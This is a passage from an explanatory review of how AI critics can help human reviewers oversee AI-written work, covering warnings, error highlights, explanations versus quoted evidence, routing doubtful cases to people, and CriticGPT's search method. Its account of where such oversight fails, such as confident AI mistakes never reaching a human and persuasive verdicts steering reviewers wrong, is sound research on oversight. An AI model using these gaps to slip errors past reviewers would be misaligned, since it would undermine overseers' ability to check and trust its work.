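A critic with this bias could explain accurately and in detail that a proposal doesn't fully answer its question, and still steer a reviewer towards the worse proposal. Checking the critique would not help, because the claim is true and the error is in how much weight it is given. Some models also used other clues of doubtful value. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of past preferences, the models often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked. This is similar to recognising a contractor's style, except that the clue is about the judge rather than the writer.

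TASTE didn't test written critiques. A model with poor overall judgment may still notice a specific defect that a researcher can confirm, such as a missing control group. But these results give little reason to trust a model's warning that a proposal is weak, or a critique that depends on the model's sense of what matters.

Experts would also have trouble confirming such a warning. Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. The 77% figure is for clear cases, after discussion. For an ordinary proposal, a reviewer who asked a colleague whether the warning was right might learn almost nothing from the reply. Larger datasets would help show where models' judgment is reliable. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,099 machine-learning proposals, taken from papers submitted to a major conference,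 with the soundness scores the conference's reviewers gave.

Models have done much better when they could learn from results as they went. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models fixed research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing resources as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks and models differ from those in TASTE, so the contrast doesn't prove that feedback made the difference, but it is a reason to expect more from a critic that can run a program and see what happens than from one that judges a research plan by reading it.

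### When to send a warning, and to whom

Before sending warnings, a designer should test the critic on similar work with known flaws and measure how much more often flagged outputs are faulty than unflagged ones. If the difference is small, as the TASTE results suggest it would be for research proposals, the warnings will mostly waste reviewers' time, and frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore useful warnings.

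If the warnings are informative, they are most useful to the person who assigns reviews, who can give a flagged program a second reviewer or order more tests without knowing what is wrong with it. A specialist with time to search can also use a warning, especially if it comes with the critic's track record on similar work. A manager who must decide within the hour whether to approve a release can do little except delay it or ignore the warning. A beginner may read the faulty line and still not see the problem.

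Software can act on a warning before any person sees it. Saunders and colleagues note that the flaw score can be used to decide whether to ask the model for a critique. A system could spend more computing time on outputs with high scores, generating several critiques and running any available tests. If a critique or test identifies a flaw that the reviewer can check, the reviewer should receive that finding instead of the score alone.

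If none does and the score remains high, the warning should go to a specialist with a note that the critic has not identified a flaw. The specialist then knows that there is no hidden explanation to ask for, and can record a fruitless search as "nothing found" rather than as proof that the work is sound. A fruitless search may be enough to approve a low-stakes summary. For code that controls access to private files, it may be safer to have someone rewrite it in a simpler form people can check.

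## Marking where the error is without saying why

With a highlight, the reviewer doesn't have to search for the error, as they would with a bare warning, but they still have to work out what is wrong. People who use AI tools seem to want at least the error's location. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed programmers a single score for a whole AI-written program. The programmers generally disliked it, and many said it would not help them find the errors.

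### How a system chooses what to mark

A trained error detector learns from texts in which people have marked errors, then predicts which words they would mark in a new text. XCOMET, a detector for machine translation, also predicts how severe each error is.

A system can use a model's uncertainty to flag possible errors without needing examples in which errors are already marked. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and the system highlights those with low probabilities. A more elaborate version runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and marks the words whose probabilities vary most. Both methods can highlight words that are correct. For example, a new variable in a program could have many sensible names, so any one of them gets a low probability. Both can also miss errors, because a model can be confident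 about something false.

Researchers can also give the text to several human editors and highlight whatever most of them change. This would be pointless in daily use, since the editors would already have corrected the text, but it shows how much highlights might help if detectors were much better.

### The QE4PE translation study

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, compared all three methods. They recruited 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the texts beforehand to produce the human-edit highlights, 24 did the main task, and 12 judged the results. The main task was to correct machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Three translators in each language worked under each of four conditions:

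- no highlights
- highlights from human edits, marked "minor" where two of the three earlier translators had changed the text and "major" where all three had
- highlights from XCOMET
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty over ten runs

The researchers timed everyone first and spread fast and slow translators evenly across the conditions.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the translations. One removed the "no" from "no significant differences", and another named the wrong enzyme. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those who did not. That is at most two or three more corrections per translator, but it is the study's best evidence that highlights help, because nobody could dispute that these were errors.

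Translators' speed with highlights varied by type of text. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical abstracts, some taking twice as long. The same proportion were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

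Overall quality differed little between the four conditions. Editing improved the translations in all of them, often by nearly as much as the scale allowed. Italian texts edited with human-edit highlights had clearly fewer remaining errors, but the pattern was weaker in Dutch.

Most translators said that the highlights, even the human-edit ones, had not made them faster, improved their work or helped them find errors they would have missed. One complaint was that the marks were "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". The results on the planted errors suggest that the translators underestimated the benefit. Translators notice the effort they waste checking false marks, but when they fix a marked error, they can't know whether they would have caught it anyway.

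### Separating errors found from edits provoked

A translator may change highlighted words because they are wrong, or only because they are highlighted. Sarti and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had seen none. If those translators had also changed the marked words more often than other words, the highlights marked real problems. If only the translators who saw the highlights changed them, the highlighting itself prompted the edits. The researchers also highlighted words at random for comparison.

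The table gives the percentage of text that translators changed. The figures for unmarked text follow from ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

| Language and source of highlights | Marked text: highlights visible | Marked text: no highlights visible | Unmarked text: highlights visible | Unmarked text: no highlights visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human edits | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
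| Italian, XCOMET | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Dutch, human edits | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |

The highlights did find problems. Unaided Italian translators changed 11–18% of the words that the highlights would have marked, compared with 6% of randomly chosen words. The figures for Dutch were 22–28% and 16%.

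The highlights affected translators differently in the two languages. Italian translators who saw them changed about twice as much of the marked text as their unaided colleagues did, and roughly three times as much of the unmarked text, perhaps because the marks made them suspicious of the whole translation. Dutch translators who saw them changed the marked text about as often as their unaided colleagues did, and the unmarked text much less often. Sarti and colleagues suspect a cultural difference. But each comparison rests on three unaided translators, and the unaided Italians changed 5% of the text while the unaided Dutch changed 14%. The rates for translators with highlights were closer, so a few unusually light or heavy editors in the unaided groups could account for much of the contrast.

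The method also treats the unaided translators as the standard. If a highlight exposes an error they all missed, the correction counts as a provoked edit. Those errors matter most in AI oversight, so anyone using this method to test a critic should also plant some known errors.

### Highlights in AI-written code and text

Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers correct three short Python programs written by Codex, an older OpenAI model, with ten minutes for each program. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed.

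| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Improbable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Tokens that earlier programmers changed | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Marking improbable tokens did not help. The marks often fell on correct code, and one programmer ignored them all because there were so many. Marks based on earlier edits made people significantly faster than marks on improbable tokens, but only marginally faster than no highlights, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, because only 44% of attempts ran out of time with these marks, compared with 70% under each of the other two conditions. However, the marks came from people who had already corrected the same programs, and no deployed system could count on having such corrections. Even with these marks, some programmers did not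 know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the line.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found a much larger effect in AI-written text. In its experiment, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3 to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool's first answer to the third question often contained a wrong measurement. Without highlights, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 53% when the tool marked low-confidence numbers in red and 58% when it also marked high-confidence numbers in green. People who saw a red number often asked again before deciding.

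Asking the tool again was more useful in this experiment than it usually is. The researchers had given the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one on that question, so a second query would usually correct the error. In ordinary use, a reviewer who asks the same model twice may get the same wrong number both times.

People may like highlights even if the highlights don't help them catch more errors. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 people rated ways of showing how well an AI answer matched its source. They preferred a version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green, and rated it easier to check than plain text. Showing the scores also raised their trust in the AI, although about half of the answer in the first experiment was false. The study did not test whether people caught the false statements. *HoT* (2025), which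 highlights the facts that support a model's answer, raises the concern that such highlights may fool people into accepting wrong answers.

### Marking the place on an X-ray

In 2022, a radiology study compared explanations that point to a place in an image with explanations that do not. Its 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six of the X-rays. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the image that supported the advice. Others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 93% of the time, against 85% for the others, and they considered the advice for about 19 seconds instead of 23. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 24% of the time, against 26% for the others, which was not a reliable difference.

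The boxes seem to have led physicians to accept the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. If the boxes had instead helped physicians see what was there, they should also have helped them notice when a suggested finding was absent. But each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 X-rays each, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the X-ray, participants saw the AI's finding alone or with a heat map of the regions behind it, a written explanation, or both. The written explanation alone made people rely on the AI too much. Adding the heat map reduced this, possibly because it gave them a place on the image to check the words against. *Fool Me Once?* also cites an earlier study of lung nodules in which maps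 of the location did not improve performance.

The medical results bear only indirectly on critiques, because boxes and heat maps show where an AI found support for its own conclusion, while a critic's highlight marks a suspected error. The results are also mixed. Among 13 studies of AI explanations of all kinds, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is more favourable, with positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies.

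### Whether the reviewer can recognise the error

A plausible hypothesis is that a highlight helps when the reviewer would recognise the error on looking at it. To catch an error, a reviewer has to look closely at the right place and then see what is wrong there:

chance of catching the error = chance of looking closely × chance of recognising it

Suppose reviewers look closely at half of the faulty passages and recognise 90% of the errors they look at, so they catch 45% of all errors. With a perfect highlight, they look closely at every faulty passage and catch 90%. If they recognise only 20% of the errors they look at, the same highlight raises the catch rate from 10% to 20%. The rate doubles in both cases, but reviewers catch 45 more errors per 100 in the first case and 10 more in the second.

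The planted translation errors fit this account, because a professional translator can see at a glance that a "no" is missing. The car experiment does too, because the wrong figure gave a large car a very small cargo space. At the other extreme, nearly all the students who clicked on the faulty line in Parnin and Orso's debugging study kept searching, and highlights did not help people decide whether to share a machine translation they could not read. Medical terms fall in between, because the translator may recognise the error only after looking up the term.

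Research on debugging tools often assumes that a programmer who sees the faulty line will understand the fault. *A Fault Localization and Debugging Support Framework driven by Bug Tracking Data* (2021) calls this the "perfect bug understanding" assumption and lists it as unrealistic. Developers don't seem to share it. In a survey cited by *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), 85% of developers wanted explanations for the locations a tool reports.

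The hypothesis still lacks a direct test, because none of these experiments varied only how recognisable the errors were. A researcher could show one group short passages, some faulty and some sound, and record how often they spot each error. A second group would then review the complete outputs with or without highlights. If the hypothesis is right, highlights should help the second group most with the errors that the first group spotted easily.

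The translation, code and search experiments all used models far weaker than today's, and many of the errors were slips a competent person could see. Current models probably make fewer such slips, and overseers increasingly judge work they could not have done themselves. Both changes would lower the chance of recognising an error, so highlights alone would probably help overseers less than they helped the translators.

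### Less scrutiny for unmarked passages

Highlights also affect how people treat the parts that aren't highlighted. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed short programs with planted problems. The researchers asked each developer to review one program alone, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. Eighteen completed all three. Unlike highlights, GPT-4's comments gave reasons, but each was attached to particular lines, so it also showed reviewers where to look.

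Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments mostly stayed on the lines it had commented on. Across 24 reviews of each kind, developers commented on 484 different lines when they worked alone and 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. Individual reviews covered about as many lines either way, so the total fell because reviewers commented on the same lines more often. An organisation that assigns several reviewers to the same code would therefore get less from each additional reviewer if they all started from GPT-4's review.

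GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. The final reviews that developers built on them contained a median of 50%, the same as the unaided reviews. If the assisted developers had kept GPT-4's findings and found half of the remaining problems, they would have reached about 71%. The shortfall may be partly because GPT-4 found the easy problems and missed the hard ones. Even so, the assisted developers added very few findings of their own.

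The Dutch translators' lighter editing of unmarked text also suggests that people neglect what isn't marked. The experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues gives no sign that programmers did this with code. With highlights based on earlier edits, programmers left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79% of all tokens when there were no highlights. But the 79% includes the error-prone tokens that the highlights would have marked, and leaving those out raises it to roughly 87%.

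One remedy is to delay the marks. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends showing the automated review only after people have finished their own. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment with an assistant that answered only when reviewers asked it something, and reports that they kept their usual routine and examined the whole codebase. Both options give up some of the time that highlights might save. If reviewers see the marks from the start, they should at least know how many errors the detector tends to miss. The designer can also plant a few errors outside the marked passages and count how many the reviewers catch.

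### Errors without a single location

Some errors have no faulty words to mark. When Sarti and colleagues deleted "no" from a translated sentence, the remaining words were all correct, so a highlight could only mark the words next to the gap. A summary that leaves out an important fact may contain no faulty sentence. If page 3 of a report contradicts page 40, either page could be wrong.

Even an ordinary bug may not belong to one line. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* points out that participants in Parnin and Orso's study fixed the same bug in different places. This makes a highlight's location harder to score, since more than one may be reasonable.

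A wider mark can include more of the context, but the reviewer then has to search inside it for the error. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) describes a survey of 386 software practitioners in which the most popular choice was for a tool to point to a whole method (a named block of code). Single statements were a close second.

If a summary omits something, the system can highlight the sentence in the original article that the summary should have covered. If two passages contradict each other, it can mark and link them so that the reviewer knows to compare them. Linked marks may also be enough for an expert when one part of a program sends a time in seconds and another part expects milliseconds. But a critic that has found such a mismatch can describe it in one short sentence, so the reviewer doesn't have to rediscover it.

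## Verdicts, explanations and evidence compared

A verdict, an explanation and evidence may not be equally useful to a reviewer deciding whether to believe an error a critic has described. Two experiments, one on fact-checking and one on translation, compared these kinds of help directly. In both, people did best with material they could check for themselves, although in the fact-checking experiment this advantage disappeared once people had more practice.

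### Ten versions of one fact-checking test

*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which people judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, were accurate. The sentences came from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence beforehand, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct.

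The researchers built an AI assistant that checks a sentence in five steps. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects relevant quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. In a sample output about strawberries and vitamin C, the assistant quotes one web page on how much of the vitamin adults need a day (40 mg) and another on how much 100 g of strawberries contains (58.8 mg). It explains that this makes strawberries a good source and rates the sentence accurate.

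To measure the assistant's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and calculated what share of the valid runs agreed with the most common verdict. They then focused on the 280 of 1,918 sentences with agreement of 62% or lower. The assistant's verdict was right on only 60.5% of these, so people who simply followed it would have done worse than people working alone.

Ten separate groups, with 72 people each on average, rated the doubtful sentences. One group had no help from the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and the last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, like a very short debate. The table shows results for five of the groups.

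| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

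The 45% is inferred from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the detailed results give 67.3%, which fits the breakdown in the table.

Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that reliably improved overall accuracy. They helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts had much larger effects, raising accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowering it by about 16 when it was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit.

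The harm seems to have come from combining a verdict with something that supported it. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw only its verdict or only its reasoning did slightly worse than unaided people, but the differences could have been due to chance. The drop was statistically reliable when people saw the verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score. People may find a verdict harder to discount when a reason or a percentage makes it look better founded.

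The overall advantage of quotations is less certain than the pattern of gains and losses. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and the result for quotations (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. Overall accuracy was also not reliably higher with quotations than with reasoning and verdicts together. The evidence that people followed wrong verdicts is much stronger (p < 0.001).

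Which kind of help works better also depends on how often the assistant is right. If people's accuracy in the last two columns stayed the same while the assistant improved, reasoning with verdicts would work better than quotations once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. People's accuracy would probably change too, so 74% is only a rough guide. But the researchers found that some other kinds of help worked better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

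### Sending doubtful cases to people

The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. A majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%, so replacing all the assistant's verdicts with human ones would have lowered accuracy. The researchers instead accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the remaining 280 sentences.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
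|---|---|---|
| The AI assistant | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, by majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with quoted evidence, by majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |

This kind of routing works only if the AI's confidence is informative and people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain could be smaller on new material.

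Practice may also explain much of the two-point advantage of evidence over no help. The unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the ratings with evidence came from a later wave that was open to people who had already taken part. When the researchers later compared experienced raters, routing gave 90.5% accuracy with evidence and 90.3% without it.

Routing also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 236 sentences, about 125 of which never went to a person. Similarly, if an organisation asks for human review only when a critic is unsure, no human will see the flaws that the critic confidently misses. Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases would at least show how common such mistakes are.

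### What changed when raters had practice

By the final wave, raters had become much better at the task. Those working alone were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, slightly better than less experienced raters had done with quotations. Adding quotations no longer reliably improved accuracy. Raters who saw the assistant's full output, including its verdicts and confidence scores, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly worse than those working alone.

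A likely reason is that practised raters had become good at finding evidence themselves, so the assistant's searches added little, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Learning may not explain the whole change, since the raters who kept returning could have been more capable to begin with. Either way, a designer who tests a critic on beginners may overestimate how much it will help experienced reviewers and fail to notice that it harms them.

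Paying people for accuracy also reduced the benefit of evidence. In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the bonus, quotations no longer gave a reliable advantage over working alone (72.4% against 68.9%). The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

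### Judging a translation without knowing the language

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants read COVID-19 public-health guidance in English with a machine translation into Spanish, and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the 20 translations safe and ten in need of review. Most of those needing review contained a serious planted error.

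Each participant judged a translation without help, then judged it again with one of four kinds of help:

- highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish text, coloured by severity
- a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by the language model Llama 3
- a back-translation, in which Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English
- a table of questions about the text, with one answer taken from the original English and another from the back-translation

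The table of questions breaks the comparison into small checks. Suppose some patients have "very mild" symptoms in the English version and "severe" symptoms in the Spanish. The table would show the question "What symptoms do some patients have?" with the two answers side by side. The answers would be blue because they differ, while matching answers appear in orange.

| Type of help | Correct before help | Correct after help | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
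|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 52 | 36 |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 69 | 48 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 68 | 26 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68 | 28 |

The last two columns count changed decisions, out of 360 for each type of help.

The question-and-answer group finished with the highest accuracy, but it had also started highest. Back-translation raised accuracy about as much as question-and-answer did, and both raised it nearly twice as much as explanations did. Each group had only about 18 people, so small differences between them are unreliable.

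People who read explanations corrected as many mistakes as people who used the two methods based on comparison, but they did worse because they also abandoned more correct decisions. They recognised 68.1% of the unsafe translations, almost the same as the 68.7% for people who used the question-and-answer table, but correctly accepted only 70.9% of the safe ones, compared with 84.8% with the table.

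Explanations therefore seem to have caused false alarms. Half of the safe translations contained a small flaw, such as a misspelling or a changed word order, so some explanations may have correctly described flaws that people then took too seriously. Ki and colleagues did not report how often the explanations were correct, so it is unclear whether people were reacting to real but minor flaws or to problems that did not exist.

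The highlights marked words in a language the participants could not read, so the result is poor evidence against highlights in general. One participant complained that the tool "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". In QE4PE, where professional translators could read the marked text, highlights helped them correct more planted errors.

Participants gave explanations, back-translations and question-and-answer tables the same average score for helpfulness, 4.39 out of 5, although explanations worked less well than the other two. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have had no reason to prefer back-translations or tables.

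### Why evidence can work better than a fuller explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. By that standard, a longer explanation is no better if the extra sentences rest on the same misunderstanding.

A quotation from a source can contradict the AI's conclusion even if the AI chose the quotation. In the DeepMind study, the assistant may have found useful passages but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. People who saw only the passages could draw their own conclusions. Similarly, a back-translation shows readers what the Spanish seems to say, and they can decide whether a difference from the original matters.

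*To Believe or Not To Believe* relates this to research on automation, which has found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information but become worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision. Judging by the figures from the paper's experiment, people caught only about 40% of the wrong answers when shown explanations, compared with roughly 74% when shown the full article and 81% when shown three selected paragraphs.

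That experiment was a particularly hard test for explanations, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A critic is instead told to look for faults, so its explanations are more likely to persuade people to reject good work than to accept bad work, as seems to have happened with the translations.

An explanation can also help people notice an error if it contains something they can check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with AI answers, some of them wrong. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation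 contradicted itself in this way, compared with 83% when the explanation was wrong but consistent.

This suggests that a critic should include the specific facts its claim depends on. A reviewer can check little from "The summary overstates the population" alone, but can do the division if given the two numbers. A critic cannot completely hide its conclusion, since pointing out a passage suggests something is wrong with it, but it can show the conflicting material first and keep its interpretation short.

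### The skill and time that evidence requires

Evidence helps only if people look at it, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link to a source. When there was no explanation, providing links still reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. People were right more often when they opened a link (60% against 49%), but they took about twice as long. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

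People using ordinary chatbots seem to check even less. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. The rates for the other chatbots were lower. Participants were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

Putting the evidence on the same screen makes a large difference. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open two source documents without leaving the page, and all but three opened at least one during the study. Explanations did not make people significantly more likely to follow wrong verdicts, which seems to conflict with the earlier results.

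One reason may be that the people without explanations also saw the AI's verdict and its confidence score. The experiment therefore tested what an explanation adds to a verdict, not what happens when people see only the evidence. The explanations also referred directly to the documents, which made them easier to check. Even so, Warren and colleagues found that people relied on explanations instead of doing some of the reading. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those with one, depending on the type of explanation.

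Selected passages save time for a reviewer who would otherwise read a whole document, but they add work for someone who would otherwise make a quick guess. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people took 46 seconds per correct judgment with the full article, 33 seconds with selected paragraphs and 25 seconds with an explanation. In the DeepMind study, people took longer with every kind of help than they did alone, and longest with raw search results.

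Short passages can also omit important information. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people shown selected paragraphs accepted fewer answers than they should have. The researchers suggest that people may reject an answer when the passages don't contain enough to confirm it.

The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to interpret the evidence. An English speaker can see that "mild" and "severe" differ, but a manager may not know what a failing test implies for a release. Such a reviewer may be able to use only the explanation in a critique, though it may be better to send the evidence to someone who can judge it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that how a system presents its sources affects whether people check them, but that the best design remains unclear.

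### Judging an answer and checking a claimed flaw

These experiments mostly tested whether help improved people's judgment of an answer, but judging the answer is only part of what a reviewer does with a critique. The DeepMind assistant could judge a sentence accurate, whereas a critique consists of alleged flaws. The DeepMind results also do not separate the assistant's false alarms from its missed errors. The translation study distinguishes safe from unsafe translations, but it did not show people the same correctly identified flaw at different levels of detail.

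*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how people check a particular flaw. Its 125 participants saw AI solutions to school mathematics problems, and most of the solutions contained a planted error. They had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the faulty step. Everyone saw the same kind of reasoning, but the layout varied.

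| Layout of the solution | Error detection rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time, with colours | 80.6% | About 60 seconds |
| Steps written like a program | 82.5% | About 60 seconds |
| A diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People found more errors and found them faster when the layout made each step easier to check. The three better layouts also displayed a summary of the problem next to the solution, so people could compare the numbers without searching for them. A critic could do the same by placing a disputed calculation next to the figures it depends on. But nine-tenths of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so the study provides little evidence on whether such layouts help people recognise correct solutions.

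*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) tested explanations of programming errors in a case where the flaw was certain. The 103 participants received a short Python program that failed to run and had up to three attempts to repair it. Some saw Python's standard error message. Others saw a version rewritten by a small Llama model, either a brief message with a hint about the repair or a longer one that explained the likely cause and how to reason about it.

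| Message | Less skilled programmers who fixed the program | More skilled programmers who fixed the program | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46% | 68% | 60% |
| Short rewrite | 54% | 82% | 71% |
| Long rewrite | 42% | 90% | 73% |

People found the short rewrites clearer and less mentally demanding than the standard messages, but the differences in repairs were not statistically significant. The rewrites may still have had an effect, because the study had only about 35 people per message, and reliably detecting a gain of 11 to 13 points would take roughly 200 to 300.

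Less skilled programmers had their lowest success rate with the long rewrite, which was meant to support them. There were only 12 or 13 of these programmers per message, so the result could easily be chance. Moraru and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation can add to the burden on someone still struggling to understand the code. If so, giving beginners more text does not reliably make up for missing knowledge.

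The rewrites may have helped most where the original message was misleading. For one of the four programs, Python's standard message pointed to the wrong line, and only three of the nine people who saw it fixed the program. The rewrites identified the correct line and the cause, and 11 of the 17 people who saw a rewrite fixed the program. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that an explanation is still useful when a program crashes somewhere other than at the mistake.

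## Deciding how many possible errors to report

An AI critic that examines a long program usually finds more possible errors than it should report. It may have a failing test for some and only an odd-looking line for others. If it reports only the best-supported ones, most of its points will be real, but it will leave out real flaws it was less sure of. Reporting the doubtful ones too would catch some of those flaws but raise many more false alarms.

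McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off both when they compared short critiques with long ones and when they compared models. The models that invented problems more often also caught more bugs.

Catching more errors can have large drawbacks. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI code reviewers, both using Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) for which engineers had already verified 1,505 comments.

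| Reviewer | Comments made | Comments that matched a verified one | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, from Alibaba | 889 | 301 | 34% | 20% |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | 5,980 | 435 | 7% | 29% |

Claude Code made 38 additional comments for each additional match with the engineers' list. The real ratio may be better, because a comment can describe a real flaw that the list omits. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found 41 concerns that at least three AI reviewers raised but that were missing from an expert list of 136 issues.

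Making fewer comments doesn't guarantee higher precision. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's Codex made 266 comments and OpenCodeReview made 728, yet OpenCodeReview had higher precision (32% against 28%) and higher recall (16% against 5%). A better critic can improve both measures, but once designers have built a critic, they face a trade-off between precision and recall when choosing how many of its findings to report.

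### CriticGPT's search method

McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT an adjustable setting for this choice. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, generates many critiques of the same answer and selects one. It relies on a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how highly human raters would score a critique. The search works as follows:

1. The software starts the critique with the marker that opens a quoted passage, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
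2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the end of each critique so that it can continue, then adds the opening marker again to force another quotation. The critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new critiques.
4. The software repeats the selection and extension until it has completed four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, for a total of 28.
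5. From all 28, the software picks the critique with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each quoted passage.

The later critiques among the 28 extend the earlier ones, so the 28 are not independent attempts. Forcing the critic to add another quotation also makes it comment even when it has no real flaw left to report, so the method depends on the reward model to give padded critiques low scores.

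The size of the bonus determines how much the final critique reports. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 3.0, while a second quotes five and scores 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first has the higher total, 3.2 to 2.9, and becomes the final critique. Raising the bonus to 0.3 puts the second ahead, 3.9 to 3.6.

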